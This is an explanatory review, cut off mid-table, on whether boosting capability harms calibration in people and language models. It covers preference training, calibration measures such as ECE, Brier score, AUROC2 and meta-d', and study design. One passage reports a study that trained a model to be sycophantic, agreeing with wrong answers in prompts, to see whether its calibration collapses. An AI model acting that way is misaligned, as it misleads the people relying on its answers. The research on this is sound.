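# Whether boosting capability harms calibration in people and language models

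## The question and the terms it uses

Stimulant drugs, practice, help from an AI system and further training can all improve what a person or a language model can do. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have mostly worked separately on whether such gains routinely come with worse self-knowledge, meaning confidence that tracks correctness less well. Baranski and Pigeau found in *Self-Monitoring Cognitive Performance During Sleep-Deprivation* (1997) that volunteers who took the stimulant modafinil during 64 hours without sleep overrated their performance on tests that included mental addition. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the probabilities given by OpenAI's language model GPT-4 matched its success rate closely before the training that turned it into a usable assistant, and less closely afterwards.

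The two cases look alike. Whether they are alike depends on some definitions that the two fields do not always share.

### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence is the probability, stated or implicit, that a person or model gives to its own answer being correct. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is the agreement between the two at each level of confidence. If a forecaster makes ten forecasts at 70% and seven come true, her confidence matches her accuracy. If only five come true, she looks over-confident, but ten forecasts are far too few to be sure, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get exactly five right about one time in ten. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single forecast at 70% either comes true or doesn't, and neither outcome shows that 70% was wrong.

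Calibration is separate from ability. Someone who gets half the questions right and says "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated, while an expert who gets 90% right and always says "99%" is not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the same point with a model that always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time. Their example also shows a limit of calibration alone, because the model's reported confidence doesn't help identify which 30% of its answers are wrong.

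The person who always says "50%" and a second person each answer 100 questions and get 50 right. The second person says "90%" on half of her answers, and 45 of those 50 are right. She says "10%" on the other half, and 5 of those are right. Both people are perfectly calibrated and equally able, but only her confidence helps a colleague with time to check half the answers decide which ones to check. She has metacognitive sensitivity, which he lacks, because her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. "Self-knowledge" covers both calibration and metacognitive sensitivity.

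### Three claims that get run together

A finding that an intervention "makes people over-confident" can mean that (a) confidence rises and accuracy does not, or that (b) both rise, but confidence rises more. Some studies described the same way show instead that (c) accuracy rises while the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones does not change. An invented quiz of 100 questions illustrates the differences.

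| | Right answers | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 60 | 60% | 64% | 54% |
| After, claim (a) | 60 | 75% | 79% | 69% |
| After, claim (b) | 70 | 85% | 88% | 78% |
| After, claim (c) | 80 | 80% | 82% | 72% |

Over-confidence is average confidence minus accuracy, when the difference is positive. It is 15 points under (a) and (b), and zero under (c). Throughout this example, confidence is ten points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so (a) and (b) describe only a shift in level. Someone in (c) makes half as many mistakes as before and his average confidence matches his accuracy, but he is no better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

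To support (a), a study must measure confidence and accuracy with and without the intervention, and have enough data to show that accuracy did not change, since a small study can miss an improvement. For (b), confidence and accuracy must also be on the same scale. Ratings from 1 to 5 can show that confidence rose, but not how far it differs from the percentage of correct answers. Initial calibration matters for both claims, because a modest rise in confidence would make people who began under-confident better calibrated.

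Testing claim (c) requires knowing the confidence in each answer, because averages over a whole test do not measure sensitivity. It also requires a measure that accounts for task performance. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, warn that most measures of sensitivity depend partly on how well the task is done, so better performance alone can make sensitivity appear to improve. A researcher using one of these measures could therefore miss (c). Metacognitive efficiency corrects for this by measuring sensitivity relative to task performance, and it can fall even when raw sensitivity holds steady.

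The same mistake is possible with over-confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned one small model in three different ways on identical data and found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy "mechanically" but left the underlying calibration problem in place. For example, a model that reports 99% confidence in every answer has a gap of 39 points when it is right 60% of the time and 19 points when it is right 80% of the time, although its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases.

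### How a language model is made

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, uses the example "The study found that". A model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men" and 3% on "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. To write, the model draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

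These probabilities come from a first stage of training on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty. The less probability the model gave to that token, the larger the penalty. Over many examples, the penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies, so training on text prediction pushes a model towards calibration as a side effect, at least for the next token.

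This stage produces a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but only continues text, even when that text is an instruction. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, addresses this by training the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same penalty as before. According to Barolo, the early instruction-following model InstructGPT was trained on roughly 13,000 human-written demonstrations, whereas modern systems often use millions of examples, many of them synthetic.

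Preference training steers a language model towards answers people prefer, and the old penalty for inaccurate probabilities no longer drives the training. People compare several answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would like a given answer. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes less compute. It skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods make preferred answers more probable, and Steyvers and Peters note that people often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are more accurate.

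This difference between the stages seems to matter. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three models of one lineage and found that the base model and the instruction-tuned one were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Comparing a base model with the finished one shows how large the combined change can be, but not which stage caused it. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which used 22,267 factual queries, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the open model Mistral-Nemo-12B rose from under 2 percentage points to about 26.

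Reasoning training is the newest of the four stages. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems, let it write out intermediate steps, and reward it when the final answer is correct. In its basic form, the reward does not depend on how confident the model was.

Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, went through all four stages in this order. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that a large version took about 47 days for the base model and 9 for everything after it. They also released the intermediate versions, so anyone can measure confidence after each stage. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that developers often leave out preference training when they build models for reasoning or for acting as agents. A result about "post-training",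 the usual name for everything after the base model, may therefore concern quite different procedures in different models.

It is also not obvious which of these stages boost capability. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of GPT-4 that the model's abilities seemed to come mainly from text prediction, and that RLHF did not improve exam results and would lower them without active effort. But RLHF greatly improved the model's results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks true statements over tempting false ones. So in the best-known case of a language model losing calibration, the training that reduced calibration improved capability on some tests and not on others. The balance between stages has also shifted since 2023, with recent gains coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

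### Where confidence can be read off

Researchers usually measure people's confidence by asking how sure they are, but they have more options with a language model. Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, such as the letter of its chosen answer on a multiple-choice question. It is harder to use for longer answers, because a sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities and shrinks with length. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answer is the same, or show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true". Verbalised confidence is what the model states in its text, as in "I am 80% sure". A model may also hedge or decline to answer, which readers take as a sign of doubt even without a number.

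These channels can give different results. Steyvers and Peters report that token confidence generally tracks correctness from one question to the next more closely than verbalised confidence does. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work in which the verbalised numbers of instruction-tuned models were sometimes better calibrated than the token probabilities. These findings are compatible because the first concerns sensitivity and the second calibration. But a claim that some form of training "harmed the model's confidence" is incomplete unless the channel is specified. The GPT-4 result concerns token confidence on multiple-choice questions, a measure ordinary users never see. The modafinil result concerns people's own assessment of how they were doing, so it is a hypothesis that the two results show the same phenomenon.

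### Why the answer matters

People decide what to check partly by how sure an answer looks. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), how a model's uncertainty was displayed changed how much participants verified its answers, according to both their own reports and logs of their clicks and searches. When the display gave uncertainty for the answer as a whole, participants did less outside checking on correct answers than on wrong ones. Readers also respond to uninformative cues. Steyvers and Peters describe findings that users judge longer answers to be more confident even when the model's internal confidence has not changed.

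The dependence is explicit in automated systems such as the content-moderation system in *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), where a model's decision stands if its estimated probability of being right reaches a threshold and otherwise goes to a human reviewer. Suppose that an undetected error costs ten times as much as a review and that reviewers catch every error. Review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 10%, so the threshold should be 90%. If answers marked 90% are right only 75% of the time, 25 errors in every hundred such answers go through instead of the ten the operator planned for. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested models from several families on recorded human decisions in five areas, including loan approval and autonomous driving, and found that the models' estimates of their own correctness were inaccurate in ways specific to each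 model.

An operator with some labelled examples can work around part of this. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an AI judge that passes its less confident verdicts to a stronger judge, using a threshold chosen by testing the rule on a small set of items whose correct verdicts are known. Such a rule can work as long as the errors are concentrated among the low-confidence verdicts, even if verdicts given 90% confidence are not correct 90% of the time. The operator can therefore often compensate for over-confidence of the kind in (a) and (b) by moving the threshold. This doesn't fix poor sensitivity, because when right and wrong answers carry much the same confidence, any threshold either lets the errors through or sends many good answers to the stronger judge along with them.

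Developers publish little that would help an operator judge the risk. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that all of them included capability scores but none included calibration. Much of the evidence about language models therefore comes from researchers working with open models, which are often smaller than the ones most people use.

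## Choosing a measure of self-knowledge

An intervention can improve one score for self-knowledge and worsen another, even when both scores come from the same answers. Suppose a person or language model answers 100 quiz questions before the intervention and 100 equally hard ones after it, using only two levels of confidence in each set.

| | Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
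| Before | 80% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Before | 40% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| After | 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| After | 70% | 40 | 21 | 52.5% |

Overall accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, and average confidence from 60% to 85%. Whether self-knowledge has suffered depends on the measure.

In the formulas, N is the number of answers. Answer i has confidence pᵢ, and its outcome yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Answers with the same or similar confidence form a group, and group k contains nₖ answers with average confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ. Without a subscript, c and a are the average confidence and accuracy over all N answers. Σ means a sum over groups when its terms have the subscript k, and over answers when they have the subscript i.

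### Gaps between confidence and accuracy

The simplest measure is signed over-confidence:

over-confidence = c − a

Mean confidence minus accuracy is zero before the intervention and 0.13, or 13 percentage points, afterwards. A negative value means under-confidence. Opposite errors cancel out, so this measure can hide large errors. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time regardless of her stated confidence scores zero if she says "90%" on half her answers and "50%" on the other half.

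Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling by taking the size of the gap in each group, whatever its direction, and averaging those:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Before the intervention, neither group has a gap, so ECE is 0. Afterwards, 60 answers have a gap of 10 points and 40 have a gap of 17.5 points, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.175 = 0.13.

Positive calibration error (PCE) is the same sum restricted to the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. In the example, both groups are over-confident afterwards, so PCE is also 0.13. In general, ECE is PCE plus whatever the under-confident groups contribute, and signed over-confidence is PCE minus that contribution. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report PCE alongside ECE because ECE can fall simply because accuracy improves during reinforcement learning. PCE only partly solves this problem,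 since it falls exactly as ECE does for a model that reports 99% confidence on everything. PCE is more useful when an intervention corrects under-confidence on some answers but worsens over-confidence on others, because ECE might then hardly change.

ECE can favour the less useful of two subjects, because calibration alone does not make confidence informative. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right. Model B gets 80% right, reporting 95% confidence whenever it is right and 60% whenever it is wrong. Model A has an ECE of zero and model B has one of 0.16, but only model B's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The subject in the worked example could reduce its ECE from 0.13 to zero by reporting 72% confidence on every question.

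ECE also depends on how researchers form the groups, a choice they rarely justify, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. Model B's ECE is 0.16 if 95% and 60% are in separate groups. The ECE falls to 0.08 if one group covers 50% to 100%, because under-confidence on the right answers then offsets part of the over-confidence on the wrong ones.

Chance, in contrast, raises ECE, because gaps count as positive whichever way they go. A perfectly calibrated subject who gave 50 answers at 80% and 50 at 40% would have an ECE of about 0.05 on average, and more groups would make it larger. The ECE in the example is zero only because the numbers are invented. In a small study, an ECE of 0.05 may be due to chance alone.

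### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

An answer given at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. In the example, the score improves slightly, from 0.200 to 0.1945, although the subject has gone from perfectly calibrated to over-confident by 13 points.

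The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best only when the reported probability is the true one. If an answer has a true chance t of being right and the subject reports p, the expected penalty is:

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = t(1 − t) + (p − t)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals t, so an honest report gives the best expected score. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, an honest report has an average Brier score of 0.21, and a report of 95% has one of about 0.27. ECE does not always favor honest reports in this way. The subject who says "72%" to everything would have a perfect ECE but a Brier score of 0.2016, which is worse than the 0.1945 of the over-confident subject, whose two levels of confidence help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

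To see why the score improved in the example, it helps to split it into three parts. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the split, which the meteorological literature worked out first:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ / N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ / N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term, reliability, is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy within groups. Lower reliability is better, despite the name. The second term, resolution, is large when the groups differ a lot in accuracy. The formula subtracts it, so higher is better. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy and is largest when the subject gets half the questions right. The split is exact here because all answers in a group have the same confidence.

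| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.018 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.202 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.200 | 0.1945 |

Reliability and resolution both got worse, adding about 0.033 to the score. Uncertainty fell by 0.038 because the subject got more questions right, and only that drop improved the score. A paper that reported only the Brier score could present the improved score as better self-knowledge.

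Part of the fall in resolution is also an effect of accuracy, since resolution can't exceed uncertainty and uncertainty shrank. Dividing resolution by uncertainty gives the share of the uncertainty that confidence resolves. That share fell from 17% to 13%, which is a smaller proportional loss than the drop in resolution from 0.040 to 0.025.

Resolution depends on how well the groups separate right answers from wrong ones, and the stated numbers have no effect on it. Fleming and Lau describe a subject who gives 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one, and who is right 60% of the time. By the formula, her resolution is already at its maximum of 0.24, because one group contains only right answers and the other only wrong ones. More varied ratings therefore could not raise it, although Fleming and Lau suggest they would. Her stated confidence is still too high, by 26 points on average.

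### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC2 is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half:

AUROC2 = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(equal confidence)

The area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists use "type 2" for a judgement about one's own judgement. To draw the curve, a researcher moves a threshold along the confidence scale and plots the share of right answers that fall above it against the share of wrong answers that do. An area of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and an area of 1 means that it separates right and wrong answers perfectly.

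Before the intervention, two thirds of the right answers have high confidence and three quarters of the wrong ones have low confidence. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has higher confidence half the time, and the two are tied five times in twelve. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC2 of 0.71. After the intervention it is 0.69. With only 100 answers before and 100 after, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so researchers who got these results in a real study could report only that they found no sign of improvement.

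AUROC2 depends only on the order of the confidence values. If the subject had said "75%" and "50%" after the intervention instead of "95%" and "70%", AUROC2 would still be 0.69, but the subject would have been under-confident by 7 points instead of over-confident by 13. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out more generally that a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount without changing its AUROC2. A study that reports only this measure can't show that an intervention makes anyone over-confident.

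The invariance holds only while the scale has room for ratings to shift without merging. If a stimulant made someone answer "100% sure" to questions that had previously received 90% and 100%, the two levels would merge and AUROC2 could change. This may explain why Fleming and Lau describe AUROC2 as free of bias in principle, while Rahnev (2025) found that it changed with bias. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev recoded people's ratings to lean towards the high or low end of the scale, and AUROC2 was about half a standard deviation higher in the high-leaning version. That couldn't happen if the recoding had kept the order and the ties intact, so the change must come from which answers end up sharing a rating.

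Older studies of memory often use gamma, a rank correlation between confidence and correctness. Rahnev found that gamma instead fell when people's confidence ratings were generally high. A drug study that used gamma could therefore report worse self-knowledge when people had only become more willing to give high ratings.

A more serious problem is that AUROC2 depends on how well the subject does the task. Guggenmos (2021) explains in *Measuring metacognitive performance* that some answers are guesses, and even a subject with perfect insight cannot know which guesses were lucky. Subjects who are better at the task guess less, so they can more easily tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In the standard model of a two-choice task, raising an ideal observer's accuracy from 60% to 72% raises AUROC2 from about 0.58 to about 0.69 with no change in insight. Fleming and Lau apply the same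 reasoning to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the worst performers misjudge themselves most. The ideal-observer model predicts noisier self-assessment in people who do worse, so the finding alone does not show that they lack a separate skill of self-assessment.

### Correcting for performance with meta-d'

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a correction. In a typical experiment the subject sees a faint striped patch that tilts clockwise or anticlockwise, and says which. The theory assumes that each patch produces an internal signal, a single number that varies from one trial to the next. Clockwise patches produce higher numbers on average, both kinds vary along a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, and the subject answers "clockwise" whenever the signal exceeds a cut-off. The distance between the two averages, in units of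 the spread, is d':

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of clockwise patches the subject calls clockwise, and the false-alarm rate is the share of anticlockwise patches the subject calls clockwise. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with 0.5 at zero. A subject who favours neither answer and is right 60% of the time has a hit rate of 0.60, a false-alarm rate of 0.40 and a d' of 0.51. If the same subject were right 72% of the time, d' would be 1.17. A subject who leans towards saying "clockwise" will get a lower percentage correct, but the same d' if the assumptions hold.

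The model also predicts how confidence should behave. A signal far from the cut-off is stronger evidence than one close to it, so an ideal observer would be more confident the farther away it falls. For any given d' and cut-off, this fixes how confidence divides between right and wrong answers. The researcher then works backwards from the subject's ratings, and meta-d' is the d' at which an ideal observer would have produced them. Both quantities are in the same units, so they can be compared in two ways:

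M-ratio = meta-d' / d'

M-diff = meta-d' − d'

A subject with a d' of 1.17 and a meta-d' of 0.93 has an M-ratio of 0.8 and an M-diff of about −0.23. Fleming and Lau read an M-ratio of 0.7 as meaning that 30% of the evidence behind the decision is lost by the time the subject rates confidence. Rahnev advises against reading it so literally, because other factors, such as inconsistent use of the confidence scale, can lower the ratio. The ratio can also exceed 1, because people sometimes notice a mistake just after they press the button, so their confidence draws on information that came too late for the decision.

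Two-way perceptual experiments suit these assumptions. The experimenter knows which of two stimuli was on the screen and can repeat it hundreds of times at one level of difficulty, so most of the variation comes from inside the observer. Nuiten, de Gee and colleagues (2024) used such a design in *Pharmacological Elevation of Catecholamine Levels Improves Perceptual Decisions, But Not Metacognitive Insight*. Each drug session had 600 trials, and participants reported both the direction of tilt and their confidence, high or low, with a single button press.

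The method also works for language models if the task has two possible answers. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three models from 2025 at least 10,000 sentences per task and asked whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, while AUROC2 did, and it followed d' closely. In one comparison, Mistral-Medium-2508 had a higher M-ratio on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek had on the positive-or-negative task, but a lower AUROC2, in line with its lower d'. Judged by AUROC2 alone, DeepSeek would have seemed to have better insight, mostly because its task was easier.

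### Why open-ended questions have no meta-d'

The questions in the worked example must have more than two possible answers, as most questions to language models do. Before the intervention, half the answers are right only 40% of the time, and the subject knows this. If those questions had only two options, the subject would switch to the other one and be right 60% of the time.

The formula for d' can't be applied directly to such questions. When a model names the capital of Australia, there is no second class of stimulus on which it could raise a false alarm. A researcher can force the calculation by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli and confidence as the response. But Cacioli shows that d' and meta-d' then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction, and any remaining differences between models reflect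 how far the data depart from the equal-spread assumption. Cacioli had used M-ratio this way in an earlier version of the same paper, and withdrew it.

Servajean and Servajean are more permissive. They say that relabelling answers as correct or incorrect extends the method to open-ended questions in practice, though they warn that some assumptions may fail. Cacioli's objection is stronger, because an M-ratio corrects for task performance only if its denominator, d', measures performance separately from confidence, and after relabelling it doesn't. Multiple-choice questions with four or five options pose a milder problem, since the usual method handles only two. Readers who see an M-ratio for a language model should first check that the task had two possible answers.

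### Is M-ratio independent of performance?

Even on two-way tasks, the correction is imperfect. Rahnev tested 17 measures on existing data. To check that they measured anything, he altered a few per cent of the trials, lowering people's confidence where they had been right and raising it where they had been wrong, and every measure fell. He then compared easy and hard trials in three datasets totalling 970 people. AUROC2 and meta-d' were more than two standard deviations higher on the easy trials. M-ratio was 0.18 standard deviations lower on average, and M-diff was 0.58 lower.

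M-diff can fall as a subject's task performance improves, even if the subject still loses the same fraction of the evidence. If M-ratio stays at 0.8 while d' rises from 0.51 to 1.17, M-diff falls from −0.10 to −0.23. Guggenmos gives the extreme case of someone who picks confidence ratings at random. Their meta-d' is zero, so M-diff equals −d' and falls as they get better at the task. Rahnev and Guggenmos both advise against using M-diff to correct for performance.

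M-ratio is much better, but its remaining error could be mistaken for a trade-off between capability and self-knowledge. In data from several thousand people, Guggenmos found that M-ratio was lower by 0.08 for each additional unit of d'. If that slope also applied within a person, an intervention that raised accuracy from 60% to 72% would lower M-ratio by about 0.05 with no loss of insight. A small fall in M-ratio after a gain in performance is therefore weak evidence for a trade-off. Guggenmos adds that some of the slope might reflect real differences in insight, for example if attention to the task leaves less for monitoring it, but the data are not enough to tell whether it does.

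M-ratio becomes unstable when performance is near chance, because it divides by a number close to zero. In Guggenmos's simulations of 250 trials at 60% correct, the same simulated people's M-ratios correlated at only 0.2 between two sessions. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d' above 1 (about 69% correct) and at least 100 trials per person, or 400 in studies that compare individuals. He still considers M-ratio a good default. When performance differs between conditions, he suggests repeating the analysis with meta-uncertainty, a noisier measure that depends slightly on performance in the opposite direction.

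### Metacognitive information

For questions with more than two answers, one alternative is to ask how much a subject's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Information theory measures that uncertainty as entropy, in bits:

H(correct) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

It is 1 bit when right and wrong are equally likely, and 0 when the outcome is certain. Normalised metacognitive information is the share of it that disappears once the confidence is known:

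[H(correct) − H(correct, given confidence)] / H(correct)

The second entropy is the average of the entropies within the confidence groups, weighted by their size. In the worked example, H(correct) before the intervention is 0.971 bits, and 0.846 bits remain once the confidence is known. Knowing the confidence therefore removes 0.125 bits of uncertainty, or 12.8% of the total. After the intervention, it removes 0.090 of 0.855 bits, or 10.6%. Like AUROC2, this measure does not change when all confidence values rise together. It does not require higher confidence to go with higher accuracy, so a subject who was reliably wrong when most confident would score well.

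Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed the measure for perceptual tasks with two options. Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, considers it unsuited to tasks with more options and offers a generalised form that uses every combination of stimulus, response and confidence. Open-ended questions have no fixed list of stimuli and responses, so the generalised form doesn't help with them. The original formula needs only a confidence value for each answer and a judgement of whether it is right, and Cacioli applies it to language models in this way. Judging whether an answer is right can be hard when many answers would be acceptable, which is a problem for all the measures here.

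Small samples inflate the estimate, because confidence and correctness always match up a little by chance. With 100 answers, the excess is about 0.007 bits for two confidence levels and about 0.05 bits for eight, which is more than half the information the subject's confidence supplied after the intervention. Cacioli and Dayan both estimate the excess by shuffling the confidence values among the answers and recalculating, then subtract it. The measure also tends to rise with the number of confidence levels that a subject uses well. Dayan considers this a virtue, but a before-and-after comparison needs the same number of levels both times.

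Cacioli calls the normalised measure one of efficiency, but dividing by H(correct) adjusts for how much uncertainty there is, not for how much of it the subject could have resolved. By Dayan's figures, an ideal observer in a two-way task with a d' of 1 would resolve only 0.052 of 0.89 bits, or about 6%, and this percentage rises with d'. A subject can therefore score higher on this measure just by getting better at the task, as with AUROC2. In Cacioli's comparison of four language models, these two measures produced the same ranking. Dayan has another version that divides by the ideal observer's information and behaves much like M-ratio, but it requires d' and so is again restricted to two-way tasks.

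### Matching the measure to the claim

The measure for claim (a), that confidence rises and accuracy does not, is signed over-confidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, reported with both components. ECE alone is not enough because it can also rise when the subject becomes less confident. AUROC2, M-ratio and metacognitive information do not measure this.

Claim (b), that accuracy and confidence both rise but confidence rises more, also calls for signed over-confidence. PCE or the reliability part of the Brier score can then show whether the excess occurs at particular levels of confidence. In the worked example, which is a case of (b), confidence rose 25 points and accuracy rose 12, but the total Brier score would not have shown this.

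The example also fits claim (c), since accuracy rose and AUROC2 did not. Taken literally, (c) means that the subject is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which either AUROC2 or normalised metacognitive information can measure. M-ratio can measure efficiency, which is how well the subject uses the available evidence. It requires a two-way task with enough trials and performance well above chance. On open-ended questions, none of these measures fully removes the effect of performance, so the comparison has to hold performance constant.

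## Setting up a fair comparison

Even a good measure can mislead if the two conditions differ in something besides the intervention. Such differences can make capability and self-knowledge appear to trade off when they don't, or hide a real trade-off.

### The same person or model, with and without

Some people are more confident than others before they take a stimulant. If students who use stimulants overrate themselves more than students who don't, the drug may be the cause, or students who overrate themselves may be more inclined to use it. Testing each person both with and without the drug removes this ambiguity.

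People also get better at a test by taking it. In *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement*, Winkler and Hermann (2019) gave 75 healthy adults the same attention tests twice in one session. A third of them received no treatment in between, and their average number of errors on the sustained-attention test still fell from 7.4 to 4.8. In a study that only tested people before and after a drug, that gain would have looked like an effect of the drug. The usual solution is for half the participants to take the drug on the first day and a placebo on the second, while the other half do the reverse.

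With a language model, a researcher can keep an untouched copy and ask both versions the same questions. It is harder to make sure the versions differ in only one way. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether rewarding a model for sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a wrong answer in the prompt, damages its calibration. Any fine-tuning might disturb calibration, so Sahoo compared the sycophantic model with both the original and a second copy fine-tuned on correct answers to quiz questions. This control was imperfect because the second copy learned from examples, while the sycophantic model learned from rewards.

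### Accuracy and the hard-easy effect

A man who reports 75% confidence on every question is over-confident by 15 points if his accuracy is 60%. If an intervention raises his accuracy but teaches him nothing about his own reliability, he becomes perfectly calibrated at 75% accuracy and under-confident by 15 points at 90%.

Most people's confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than their accuracy does, so they are over-confident on hard questions and under-confident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in the stated confidence of 11 models. Across all question sets, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were over-confident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, where they got 59% right, but all except the smallest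 model were under-confident on science trivia and school reading passages.

Logic puzzles differ from science trivia in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test in which only difficulty varies. They tell the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the true probability from US life tables. From the hardest version (within one year) to the easiest (within 20), the true probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%, while the models' average confidence rose less, from 34.2% to 80.5%.

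Michael and colleagues say the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Someone who can't tell exactly how hard a question is will stay near their usual level of confidence, which is too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones. On this account, the effect doesn't require vanity or wishful thinking, so finding it in a language model is unsurprising.

Models differ from people in how strong the effect is. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that three older models responded less to difficulty than people do. GPT-4o, for example, got 96% of college biology questions right and 35% of expert-level chemistry questions, and its expected calibration error rose from 4 to 49 points. The human data came from an earlier experiment with different questions, so the size of the gap between people and models is uncertain.

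The models of 2025 also differed widely. On the life-expectancy test, a model whose confidence did not vary with difficulty would become one point more over-confident for every point by which the best achievable score fell. Michael and colleagues put this increase at 0.996 points for Claude Haiku 3. The average was 0.73 for six chat models and 0.17 for five reasoning models. However, difficulty is unusually easy to see in this test, since a one-year margin is obviously tighter than a 20-year one. It was less visible in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam. The models could identify the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their own success.

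The hard-easy effect can distort a study in the same way as the man who always says "75%", though less severely. An intervention that raises accuracy makes the same questions easier for the recipient, so over-confidence tends to shrink even if self-knowledge doesn't change. A night without sleep tends to make the questions harder and so increase over-confidence, again without any change in self-knowledge.

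### Holding accuracy constant

One remedy is to adjust the difficulty until accuracy is the same in both conditions. In perceptual experiments, a common rule makes the next trial harder after two right answers in a row and easier after every wrong one. Difficulty then settles where the chance of getting two in a row right is 50%, which corresponds to about 71% accuracy on each trial. Researchers adjusted difficulty in a study of the beta-blocker propranolol.

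The method has drawbacks. Accuracy no longer shows the gain in capability, so researchers must report the difficulty that each person reached. Difficulty should also stay fixed during the trials being analyzed. If it keeps changing, people will give high confidence on the easy trials and low confidence on the hard ones, which raises AUROC2 even if they are no better at judging trials of the same difficulty. And if a drug improves someone's eyesight, keeping her accuracy the same means showing her fainter patches when she takes it. She may report less confidence just because the patches look faint.

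The other remedy is to keep the questions the same and match accuracy in the analysis. The table shows hypothetical results for a test with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions.

| Questions | Accuracy before | Confidence before | Accuracy after | Confidence after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 85% | 85% | 95% | 93% |
| Medium | 70% | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Hard | 50% | 65% | 70% | 75% |

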